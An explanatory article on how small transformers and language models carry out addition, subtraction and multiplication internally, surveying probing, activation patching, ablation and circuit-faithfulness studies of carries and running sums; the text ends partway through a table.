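# Carries, running sums and heuristics: how transformers do arithmetic internally

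## Carries, running sums and the ways of finding them inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. With enough training, it can learn arithmetic this way, continuing "47 × 86 =" with "4042". Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are right, without anyone programming in a rule for multiplication. The weights encode whatever method the network learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such methods from a network's internal computations.

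Arithmetic suits this research because researchers know roughly what to look for. Anyone can check the answer to a sum, and the school procedure gives at least one exact method with known intermediate quantities. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, point out that for most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a mechanism that looks convincing may still be an artefact. Experiments usually make the model answer without writing out its steps. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, observe that if the model may write them out, the computation ends up in the text, so there is nothing left to find inside the model.

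### Columns and carries

School addition and long multiplication both go column by column from the right. Column k holds the digits with place value $10^k$, so column 0 is the units and column 1 is the tens. Here $a_i$ is the digit of the first number in column i, and $b_j$ is the digit of the second number in column j.

The column sum $s_k$ is what the two numbers contribute to column k directly. In addition it is $a_k + b_k$. In multiplication it is the sum of all digit products $a_i b_j$ with $i + j = k$, since tens times tens makes hundreds. The carry-in $g_k$ is the amount that arrives from the columns to the right. Adding the two gives the running sum $t_k$, whose last digit is the answer digit $c_k$ and whose remaining digits become the next carry:

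$$t_k = s_k + g_k, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad g_{k+1} = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor, \qquad g_0 = 0$$

For 47 × 86 the recursion runs as follows.

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry-in | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| 2 | 4×8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer digits, read from the bottom, give 4042. The leading 4 is entirely carry, because its column has no digit products. If column 1 had carried 7 instead of 8, the answer would have begun with 39 instead of 40.

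Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that the digit in column k depends on every digit product in that column and in all the columns to its right. They also conclude that a network that stores the running sum needs no other record of those columns, because the running sum determines both the digit and the carry. For example, $t_1 = 84$ gives the digit 4 and the carry 8.

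Carries are also much larger in multiplication than in addition. When two numbers are added, the carry is 0 or 1. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, a single column can contain four products of digits, each as large as 81, and the carry reached 30 in the data that Satariyan and colleagues used.

### Writing the answer from the left

A language model writes numbers as people do, with the largest place first, but carries move in the opposite direction. In 555 + 446 = 1001, the units column sums to 11 and sends a carry to the tens. The tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so the carry passes through both and produces the leading 1. If the 6 were a 4, there would be no carry and the answer would be 999. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the question, and a model writing from the left must work out the carries before it writes anything. Quirke and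 colleagues found small transformers that do this by narrowing down each uncertain carry before the answer begins.

In most sums, a few nearby columns are enough to determine a carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) sorts the columns of an addition by their effect on carries. A column sum of 8 or less stops any carry, 10 or more always produces one, and exactly 9 passes on any carry it receives. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so with random digits the probability that w given columns all sum to 9 is $10^{-w}$. A model that looks only three columns to the right therefore has enough information to determine 999 digits in a thousand.

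*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) argues that writing the units first removes the difficulty in addition, because each new digit then depends only on the two operand digits above it and a carry of 0 or 1. In the usual order, the leading digit of the answer depends on all the operand digits. The model doesn't need to keep the carry in memory, because it can be worked out from the column just written. In the tens column of 555 + 446, for example, the operand digits add to 9 but the written digit is 0, so a carry must have come in, the running sum must be 10, and the next column receives a 1. In the paper's experiments, reversing the output took small models abruptly from failing at three-digit addition to doing it perfectly.

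Multiplication benefits less from writing the answer units first. Each written digit determines the running sum only up to a multiple of ten, so with carries as large as 30, several values of the next carry may still be possible. Bai and colleagues wrote their products in this order, and ordinary training still failed on four-digit numbers.

A model that writes its answer units first does not necessarily learn to add from the units up. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order learned faster than models that wrote the units first, and both learned the thousands digit first and the units last. The researchers attribute this to training picking up the strongest correlations in the data first, since with random operands the leading digit of the answer is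 the only one that correlates with any single operand digit.

### Numbers as tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, and model families split numbers differently. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models have one token for each number of one, two or three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that "100" is one token for Llama 3, three for Gemma and Qwen, and four for Mistral and Phi, which add a token for a leading space.

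The way a tokenizer splits numbers can determine whether their digit columns line up for addition. Grouped in threes from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and neither piece covers the same columns as 678. Grouped from the right, it becomes 12 and 345, and 345 lines up with 678. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), using commas to force right-to-left grouping raised an OpenAI chat model's accuracy on the paper's addition problems from 75.6% to 97.8%, with eight solved examples in the prompt.

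Tokenization also determines where a carry could occur. With one token per digit, information about the units has to move from one token position to another. A model with three-digit tokens predicts the full answer to 226 + 68, 294, in a single step, and any carry between units and tens happens within that step. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) concentrates on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 because they use multi-digit tokens, so if they still handle hundreds, tens and units separately, the tokenizer cannot be the cause.

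### The parts of a transformer

Each token position has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. This accumulating vector is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after any layer as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all components so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

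A transformer has two main types of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head copies information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the positions it can attend to, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the local residual stream. When a model with single-digit tokens is about to write a tens digit, any information it uses from the units has to come through an attention head. An MLP works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which activates for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its activation.

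The network converts the last residual stream vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often prefer to measure effects in logits because contributions to a logit add up, while the same contribution can change the probability by very different amounts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit. Depending on the logit's starting value, this may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

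### Reading a carry out with a probe

The simplest way to test whether a model adding two-digit numbers computes the carry into the tens column is to train a probe. A researcher runs the model on many sums, records its activations (internal values, such as the residual stream at one layer and position), and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether each sum has a carry. A running sum can take many values, so the probe is a regression instead. Bai and colleagues, for example, looked for a single vector whose dot product with the residual stream gives the running sum $t_k$.

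If the probe succeeds on new sums, the activations contain enough information to work out the carry, but the model may not have computed it. The carry in 47 + 25 follows from the digits 7 and 5, and a flexible probe with access to both digits may learn to do the addition itself. The usual precautions, as Barez and colleagues describe them, are to keep the probe linear and to compare it with one trained on random labels, which shows how much the probe can achieve by fitting noise.

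Even a real carry signal may not affect the answer. It can be left over from an earlier step, and later layers may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues, for language tasks, that probing cannot determine whether a model needs a property for its task. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions must then test.

### Swapping a carry by activation patching

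Activation patching is the main intervention. The researcher runs the model on a source problem and saves an activation, then runs it on a second problem and replaces the activation at the same site with the saved one. If the output changes in the way the hypothesis predicts, the patched site matters.

To test for a carry, the source can be 47 + 25 = 72 and the destination 43 + 25 = 68. The tens columns both sum to 6, so the answers' tens digits differ only because the units column in 47 + 25 produces a carry. If the patched site holds that carry, the model should now start its answer to 43 + 25 with a 7 instead of a 6, because the patch adds the carry from the source problem. Satariyan and colleagues pair their multiplication problems on the same principle, matching the column sums as closely as possible.

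The pair can't show whether a site holds the carry or the running sum, which is 7 in the source and 6 in the destination, because copying either one gives the same result. A source with a different column sum can separate the two. In 57 + 25 = 82, the tens digits sum to 7 and receive a carry of 1. Copying the carry from this source still changes the destination's digit to 7, while copying the running sum changes it to 8.

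The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of problems. After the last layer, the residual stream at the position that predicts the tens digit fully determines that digit. Patching it in from another problem therefore reproduces that problem's answer, even in a model that has memorised every sum and never computes a carry. Satariyan and colleagues use last-layer patches only to check that the set-up works. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component in a late layer has already received the results of all the layers before it, so a successful patch there does not show where the computation happened. Evidence about a carry has to come from earlier layers, where the rest of the network can still use information from other positions and override the patch.

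A successful patch shows that changing the site is enough to change the output. A patch with no effect is much weaker evidence, because the site may hold the carry while a second copy at an unpatched position keeps the answer the same. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough. Disabling one input has no effect, so a researcher who only disables them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

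### Removing components, and how much a circuit explains

Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many problems. If an attention head delivers the carry, averaging would make it send the same signal for every sum, and one would expect some answers to be off by one in the tens while the units stay correct. Damage to all the digits would suggest that the head does something broader. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching over ablation, because removing an activation disturbs everything it is used for, while patching in an activation from a well-chosen source problem changes only one property.

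Ablation can also test a whole explanation. Researchers call a set of components that supposedly does the task a circuit. They ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance survives; that share is the circuit's faithfulness. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

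Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, measured with only the circuit c intact, with the whole model M intact, or with everything ablated (∅). If the circuit alone scores 0.9, the full model 1.0 and the fully ablated model 0.2, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. As a useful control, Quirke and colleagues keep a random set of components the same size as the circuit and check that it fails.

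Faithfulness is an average, so it can hide failures on rare cases. If only one sum in a thousand in the test set contains a long cascade, a circuit that gets all of those sums wrong can still score close to 1.

### Three hypotheses

Experiments on arithmetic test whether a trained transformer uses a learned algorithm, memorised sums or a collection of partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues start with the first two possibilities but argue for the third, which they call a bag of heuristics.

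A model that works as a lookup table has stored individual problems with their answers. It should do well on sums from its training data and fail on the rest, and a sum with a cascade of carries should be no harder for it than any other equally familiar sum. Counting the possible sums can sometimes rule this out. There are 10 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, while the models of Quirke and colleagues have about 10 million parameters and saw well under 1% of those pairs in training. There are only a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, so this argument is much weaker for large language models doing short sums.

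A general addition procedure should work on unseen sums as well as familiar ones, at least up to the number length the model trained on, and long chains of carries should not make it less accurate. If a network uses such a procedure, some site inside it should hold a carry or an equivalent quantity, and swapping that quantity should shift the output digit by the right amount whatever the operands are.

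Partial rules are harder to identify. One neuron might make answers in a certain range more likely, and another might do the same for answers with a certain last digit. Enough of these rules together single out the correct number. A model that works this way gets most unseen sums right, because they match patterns it has already learned. Its errors should cluster in sums its rules don't cover, most obviously those with a long cascade of carries. Removing one rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums that match its pattern.

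Test accuracy on random sums is a poor way to tell the last two accounts apart. Kim and No trained small transformers on 32-digit addition, using a variant that fills in blanked-out digits in any order. One model, whose training gave extra weight to digits it already predicted with high probability, solved 99.9% of ordinary sums but only 2.6% of sums with at least 28 consecutive columns adding up to 9. A model of the same size with standard training solved 99.2% of the second group, so the architecture could do the task.

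The accounts can also be true together. A child who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper looks up 7 × 6 in a memorised table and then follows a procedure for the carries. A transformer may likewise store small arithmetic facts and still compute a running sum, or compute a carry in one column and estimate it in the next.

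## Small transformers trained to add: carry signals found and tested

Researchers understand carries best in networks trained only on addition. These networks have a few layers and a vocabulary of about a dozen symbols, so a researcher can examine every attention head at every position. Training one takes an hour or less, so researchers can also train many copies and check whether they all learn the same method.

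### One layer and three columns

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Each digit was a token, and the model wrote the answer starting with the leftmost digit. When Quirke, Neo and Barez later trained a model of the same design, it made 12,621 errors per million problems.

The one-layer model does no useful computation before the equals sign. When Quirke and Barez replaced its activations at each earlier position with their averages, its answers hardly got worse. From the equals sign onwards, the model computes one answer digit per token, one step before writing it.

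At each step the heads read three neighbouring columns. To produce the answer digit in column 3, one head reads the operand digits in that column and outputs the last digit of their sum. The head reading column 2 distinguishes between a sum of 10 or more, a sum of exactly 9, and anything less. The head reading column 1 signals only whether that column produces a carry. The MLP combines these signals into a digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that it works as a lookup table with 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 entries, but they did not test this.

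Their ablations support the division of labour between the heads. They measured the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct digit less probability, on problems without carries. Averaging out the head that reads the column itself raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Averaging out either of the others raised it only to 0.08, as expected if those heads deal with carries.

A window of three columns is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry starts in the units, passes through the tens and ends in the hundreds. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry starts in the units and has to reach the thousands, but the window for the thousands column goes back only as far as the tens. The loss was low on sums like the first and high on sums like the second.

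The model wrote 555 + 446 as 0901 instead of 1001. The limited window explains the missing leading 1, which is out of range, but not the 9 in the hundreds place, because that digit's window reaches the units. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez published gives 0001. The 9 suggests that the trained model applies even the three-column rule unreliably. Quirke and Barez describe the rule for sums of 9 as only partly implemented, and suppose that a model this small prioritizes the more common single carries.

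Quirke and Barez had already raised the share of sums with cascading carries in the training data. Quirke, Neo and Barez raised it further, tried four and five heads, and added an extra token before the answer to give the model more computation. None of these changes lowered the loss of a one-layer model. The smallest model that did clearly better had two layers with three heads each.

A separate group, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), reported much the same result. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add and found that different heads handled column sums and carries. Each head concentrated on only three adjacent digits, which they give as the reason learning was so erratic on sums where a carry passes through a column.

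### Two layers: adding first, carrying second

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, compared one-layer and two-layer models on three-digit addition with answers below 1,000. The models trained on 30% of the 500,500 possible problems. The main models produced all three answer digits at once, so they did not have to produce the hundreds digit before the units digit. Six two-layer models with different random starting weights all reached perfect accuracy, while one-layer models did not.

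To see what each of the two layers does, Kruthoff used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. After the first layer, the main direction separated column sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, and the next direction separated sums of exactly 9 from the rest. After the attention heads of the second layer, the main direction separated columns that receive a carry from columns that do not. The model thus works out which columns send a carry in the first layer and which columns receive one in the second.

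Ablation showed that attention and the MLP have distinct roles in the second layer. In each model, one of the layer's two attention heads mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff calls it the decision head. The table shows average results over the six models after removing either this head or the final MLP.

| Removed | Problems | Digit examined | Correct | Wrong by exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
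| Decision head | No carries | Hundreds | 52% | 48%, too high |
| Decision head | No carries | Tens | 31% | 69%, too high |
| Decision head | Carry from tens only | Hundreds | 100% | 0% |
| Final MLP | No carries | Hundreds | 90% | 10%, too high |
| Final MLP | Carry from tens only | Hundreds | 14% | 86%, too low |
| Final MLP | Carry from units only | Tens | 10% | 90%, too low |

The models often add an unnecessary carry without the decision head and mostly leave out necessary carries without the final MLP. Almost all the errors are off by exactly one, which is good evidence that these parts handle the carry and little else. However, the decision-head figures vary between models, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points.

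In one model, Kruthoff traced the carry step to about 86 of the 128 neurons in the final MLP, or two thirds of the layer, by selecting those that were more active on problems with carries. Removing these neurons made every digit that needed a carry exactly one too low and left every other digit correct.

Three-digit sums below 1,000 are a weak test of long cascades, since a carry can only pass through the tens column. A model for four-digit sums, where a carry can pass through two columns, was also perfectly accurate and had the same layout. But models trained on three-digit sums solved only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums. Adding 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 training problems raised this to 93% in one model, but that model's final MLP no longer had a clear role in adding the carry.

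Kruthoff then looked for the same structure in three language models with 7 billion parameters: Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr. On 1,000 four-digit sums they scored 33%, 87% and 85%. In each, a pair of attention heads attended to the operand digits one column at a time, and removing one such pair cut the scores to 17%, 30% and 34%. In Llemma, the residual stream from about layer 15 onwards separated columns that sum to 10 or more, and later layers rearranged it according to whether a carry was due, much as in the small models.

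Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Removing heads that fetch operand digits would damage addition whatever method the model used, with few exceptions. A grouping by carries could also exist without affecting the answer, and nobody swapped a carry in these models to test whether it does.

### Training for cascades

In the 2026 revision of their study, Quirke, Neo and Barez aimed to train models that add correctly before explaining how the models do it. They trained 46 small transformers: 16 on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. Nearly all had two or three layers, and the numbers had five to fifteen digits. Every training step used newly generated problems, and 60% of the data was enriched with rare cases. To produce cascades, the generator picked some columns at random and changed one operand so that those columns summed to 9.

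Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors per million problems in each operation they had learned. The two-layer addition models for five to thirteen digits made at most three. Subtraction was harder, and five of the seven subtraction-only models made hundreds or thousands of errors per million.

### Resolving carries from the left

The method that Quirke and colleagues recovered from these models starts by labelling each column with its effect on carries, using the same three classes as Kim and No:

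$$u_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_k \ge 10 \quad \text{(carry)} \\ 0 & \text{if } s_k \le 8 \quad \text{(no carry)} \\ U & \text{if } s_k = 9 \quad \text{(uncertain)} \end{cases}$$

The one-layer model already had a head with these three states. The step it lacked was a rule for combining labels across any number of columns. If the label on the left is definite, it stands; if it is uncertain, the label on its right replaces it:

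$$x \circ y = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \text{ is } 0 \text{ or } 1 \\ y & \text{if } x = U \end{cases}$$

Combining the labels of column k and all the columns to its right gives the carry into column k + 1:

$$g_{k+1} = u_k \circ u_{k-1} \circ \dots \circ u_0$$

If every column down to the units sums to 9, the result is still U, which counts as 0 because no column has started a carry. The last step adds the carry-in to the last digit of the column sum and drops any ten, as in school addition.

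For 555 + 446 the calculation looks like this, with the columns in the order in which the model writes them.

| Column | Column sum | Label | Carry-in | Last digit of column sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | U ∘ U ∘ 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | U | U ∘ 1 = 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | U | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The combination rule is associative, meaning that (x ∘ y) ∘ z always equals x ∘ (y ∘ z). A model can therefore combine neighbouring columns and merge the partial results later, without waiting for the units. In a five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues studied, the label for the hundreds column appears as soon as the model reads the second number's hundreds digit. The tens label appears one token later, and at the units digit the model combines the tens and units. At the equals sign it combines this result with the remaining columns, which gives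 the leading digit of the answer.

The same model repeats some of this work. Before it writes the hundreds digit, it labels the tens column again from the operand digits, and it uses the stored combination of tens and units only when that combination disagrees with the new label. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the model first learns to look one column to the right, which is enough for most sums, and later learns to correct for cascades.

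They also wrote the method as an ordinary program and ran it on a million additions without an error. This shows that the method works, but only experiments on the networks can show that the networks use it.

### Evidence from inside the models

Principal component analysis supports the labels. The outputs of attention heads expected to compute a column's label form three clusters, one each for carry, no carry and uncertain. The clusters' shapes vary between heads, but the three groups are the same. Like probing, this doesn't show that later layers use the labels, and Quirke and colleagues rate their confidence in this evidence as medium.

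Patching tests whether the resolved carry affects the answer. The aim is to change only the deciding carry, which determines whether a carry arrives in a given column. For the hundreds digit of 555 + 446, the units column decides this, because the tens sum to 9. In 555 + 443 = 998, the tens and hundreds have the same labels, but the units no longer produce a carry. Patching the resolved carry from this problem into the first should change the hundreds digit from 0 to 9 and leave the other digits alone. In the models that Quirke and colleagues examined most closely, patches that toggled only the deciding carry changed only the affected digit. In control patches, the source and destination had the same deciding carry, which guards against the possibility that any disturbance at the site would have changed the digit.

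A finer form of patching replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. Quirke and colleagues used it to trace the resolved carry from several attention heads to an MLP at the position where the model writes the digit. This MLP combines the carry with the last digit of the column sum. Some of the information passes through the equals sign's position but does not originate there.

Quirke and colleagues also varied the carry signal gradually between its no-carry and carry values. The MLP's output held steady, then jumped from one digit to the next. They found this in addition models of five sizes, from five to thirteen digits, and in models that also subtract. The jump fits a method that treats the carry as a yes-or-no quantity. A model that combined many weak hints about the size of the answer could have responded more smoothly.

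The last test is whether the circuit is enough on its own. Quirke and colleagues count each attention head or MLP at one token position as a node, which gives 152 nodes in a five-digit, two-layer model. Keeping the 48 nodes in their map and destroying the rest preserved 0.94 of the accuracy, compared with 0.00 for 48 random nodes. The 0.06 loss shows that the map leaves out something the model uses, even for addition.

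### What changes from one model to the next

All the accurate models compute the last digits of the column sums, three-way labels and a resolved carry, and an MLP combines them at the end. A task done by one head in one model may be done by a different head, or by two heads, in another. Some models also compute a plain yes-or-no carry for each column, which the three-way label makes unnecessary. The labels for different columns can appear in an almost random order, which the combination rule allows.

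A small model does not always learn a readable circuit. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model with one head per layer on two-digit addition. It added correctly, but information about each token spread to all the positions. When they penalised connections between positions during training, the model still added correctly and used a much simpler method. It paired up the digits in the first layer and later attended to the carry only when one was needed.

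### Reusing addition for subtraction

Each part of the method has a counterpart in subtraction. A column borrows from the column to its left if its top digit is smaller than its bottom one, and doesn't borrow if the top digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right borrows from it. When the answer is negative, the two numbers swap roles. A model trained on both operations must therefore handle three types of question: addition, subtraction with a positive answer and subtraction with a negative one.

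Quirke and colleagues started some of these mixed models from the weights of a trained addition model. Training adapted most of the inherited nodes to new roles rather than building a separate subtraction circuit alongside the old one. A head that had supplied the last digit of a column sum typically came to supply the corresponding digit for all three types of question. In one model with 48 inherited nodes, 42 contributed to addition, 40 to subtraction with a positive answer and 29 to subtraction with a negative answer. Mixed models trained from scratch also shared nodes between the operations. Repeatedly copying the addition circuit's weights back in to preserve it made training much less successful.

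The final layer uses the question's operator and the answer's sign to select the right result from those available. When Quirke and colleagues patched in the whole state that carries this selection, 96% of subtraction digits changed to the correct addition digit. No single direction in the activations could produce the same switch, although single directions did carry the borrow. These results come from one six-digit model.

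Pretrained language models seem to share less between addition and subtraction. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the neurons selected for the two operations overlapped by only about 9 to 20%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Quirke and colleagues, who counted whole heads and MLPs, because an MLP that serves both operations may use different neurons for each.

The mixed models rely partly on a heuristic. A positive answer is more likely when the first digit of the question is 8 or 9, and the models use this clue as soon as they process that digit, before they reach the operator or the second number. Networks that follow an exact method for carries can thus also learn a partial rule that is sometimes wrong but helps on average.

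### How redundancy misled ablation

Quirke and colleagues mapped circuits by ablating nodes one at a time and recording which answer digits became less accurate. This worked fairly well for addition but failed for a six-digit model that both added and subtracted. With only the mapped nodes intact, that model still gave every answer the right sign but got certain subtraction digits wrong.

The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow to those digits. Three heads carried the same signal, so removing any one of them did almost nothing, and the map listed them as unimportant for those digits. Patching all three together flipped the digit every time, but never when the patch came from a problem with the same deciding borrow. Restoring about ten such nodes to the circuit brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. Adding random nodes made little difference until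 about 80 were added.

In an eight-digit mixed model, by contrast, a single head delivered the borrow. In the addition models, redundancy grew with the length of the numbers. No single node was necessary, but removing every node with the same job damaged the answers, and the difference between the two effects widened as digits were added. Kruthoff had found something similar in three-layer models, where removing any one head from the last two layers had no significant effect on accuracy.

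Redundancy also affects circuits for language tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how backup heads can contribute more when a researcher ablates the heads that normally perform the task. It points to restoring components in a corrupted model as a remedy. Restoring either of two redundant components then recovers the answer, so the test detects both. When a task needs two components together, restoring one isn't enough, and corruption is the better test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that some automated methods based on corruption alone find only part of a redundant group, and that methods using linear approximations to save computing time can miss the group entirely.

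Another option is to remove several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. The method finds backup heads that ablating one head at a time misses. The known circuit for this task is one of the most closely studied in any language model. Adding the method's top eight heads to it reduced the mismatch between the circuit's response to ablation and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24, which leaves about half of the mismatch unexplained.

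### Where the account stops

Quirke and colleagues ran their most thorough causal tests on four models, the six- and eight-digit versions of the addition-only model and of the model that both adds and subtracts. For the other models, the evidence for a shared structure comes from an automated search and from ablation, which has a known blind spot. The researchers ran the sufficiency and restoration tests on one trained copy of each model.

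The experiments show heads delivering the resolved carry and an MLP using it, but they do not show any single head selecting the deciding column. It is also unknown where the borrow is first resolved in subtraction. For numbers of ten to thirteen digits, the activations for carry and no carry lie close together, and linear probes separate them only weakly. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the signal occupies a smaller range as the number of columns grows while the algorithm stays the same, but the probe results don't establish where the carry comes from at those lengths.

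They do not claim that large language models add this way. Their networks are far smaller and were trained only on arithmetic, and they point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds by a different, mixed method.

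## Small transformers trained to multiply: a decodable running sum

A small transformer can learn to add from questions and answers alone, but the same training often fails on four-digit multiplication. Looking for a running sum inside a multiplication model therefore first requires a training method that works. Bai and colleagues used one, then compared the resulting model with an otherwise identical one that had failed to learn multiplication through ordinary training.

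### Ordinary training stalls in the middle columns

Both models had two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. They trained on 80,800 problems such as 8331 × 5015, with the operands and the answer written units digit first. Four-digit by four-digit multiplication was the simplest case in which ordinary training failed and the other method succeeded. Two layers with four heads each was the smallest network in which the other method worked.

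Ordinary training shows the network only the question and the eight answer digits. Accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the data, with about 1% of answers and 81% of digits correct, and 60 passes brought no improvement. The model did just as badly on the problems it had trained on, so it had not memorised them. A network with 12 layers and eight heads also got 1% of answers right.

The model learned columns 0, 1 and 7 of the answer almost immediately and column 2 later, but it never learned the middle columns, 3 to 6. The digit in column 3 depends on ten digit products, four of them from its own column. By then the only errors left to correct were in the middle columns, but they stopped shrinking. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that small adjustments cannot improve.

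### Writing out the steps, then removing them

The method that worked is called implicit chain-of-thought. A chain of thought is the working that a language model writes before its answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, 2024) start with a model that writes out long multiplication. For 12 × 34 it writes 48 and 360, the products of 12 with 4 and with 30, and then 408. They then continue training while removing the working a little at a time, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remain. As the written working shrinks, the model has to do more of the calculation in its activations.

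Deleting from the right worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the early steps are easier to absorb because the model can spread them over all the positions of the question, whereas the late steps depend on the early ones and would have to fit into the few positions just before the answer.

The method is also unstable, since every deletion changes the task. In one comparison on nine-digit multiplication, two runs differed only in random seed, but one learned the task and the other failed. When training succeeded, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps.

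Bai and colleagues applied the method to their two-layer network, deleting eight tokens of working per pass through the data. After 13 passes, the network solved all 1,000 test problems. The written working also included a running total of the rows (408 in the example above), which is different from the running sum of a column. The column running sums for 12 × 34 are 8, 10 and 4, and the 10 appears nowhere in the working. If the finished model holds column running sums, it can't simply have copied them from the text.

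A theoretical result on parity may help explain why the method succeeds where ordinary training fails. In parity, each input is 1 or −1 and the network must find the product of a hidden subset of them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can learn this task if training shows the intermediate products and then removes them in stages. With 16 relevant inputs, four layers and four stages are enough. When the subset is large, gradient-based training on answers alone provably can't learn the task from a manageable number of examples, even though the network can represent a solution. The proof covers a simplified transformer and doesn't directly address multiplication.

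### Which digits affect which

Bai and colleagues checked whether each operand digit affected the answer digits in its own column and the columns to its left, and no others. For each pair of operand digit and answer digit, they replaced the operand digit with a random one in 1,000 problems and measured how much the answer digit's logit changed.

In the model trained with disappearing steps, each answer digit depended on the operand digits that determine it. In the model with ordinary training, the middle answer digits did not depend properly on the operands' low digits, which are needed to get the carries right.

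This test measures how a digit in the question affects the answer, but not what happens in between. To look for the running sum itself, the researchers trained a probe for each column on the residual stream in the second layer, after the attention heads had added their outputs and before the MLP. They used the position where the model is about to write the digit in column k. Attention has finished by this point, so any information the answer needs from other positions must already be there. Each probe was a single vector, fitted by linear regression to predict the running sum $t_k$.

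For columns 2 to 6, the probe's average error was much smaller in the successful model than in the failed one. A linear probe cannot multiply digits itself, so the difference between the models is meaningful. But a smaller error doesn't mean the probe recovers the running sum exactly. In column 3 the running sum can be as high as 350, so a model that tracked only the rough size of the digits would beat guessing by a wide margin. A probe would have to come within half a unit of the running sum to determine the answer digit.

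Bai and colleagues also did not swap the running sum between problems to see whether the answer changed to match, so it remains open whether the model uses the sum in that form.

### One answer digit, step by step

The hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 is 9. Three products of digits fall in that column: 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens column has a running sum of 16 and carries 1, so the hundreds column has a running sum of 19.

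Bai and colleagues worked out how the model gathers these products by looking at where its heads attend, averaged over 1,000 problems. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits at a time, one from each operand. It does this at many positions, including those of the question, and the result stays at that position for later use. When the model is about to write an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the right pairs. For the hundreds digit, the positions include these:

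| Position | Digits collected there by the first layer | Products in 8331 × 5015 | Column they belong to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second number | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | 3 × 1 = 3; 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| Units digit of the answer | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | 3 × 5 = 15; 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

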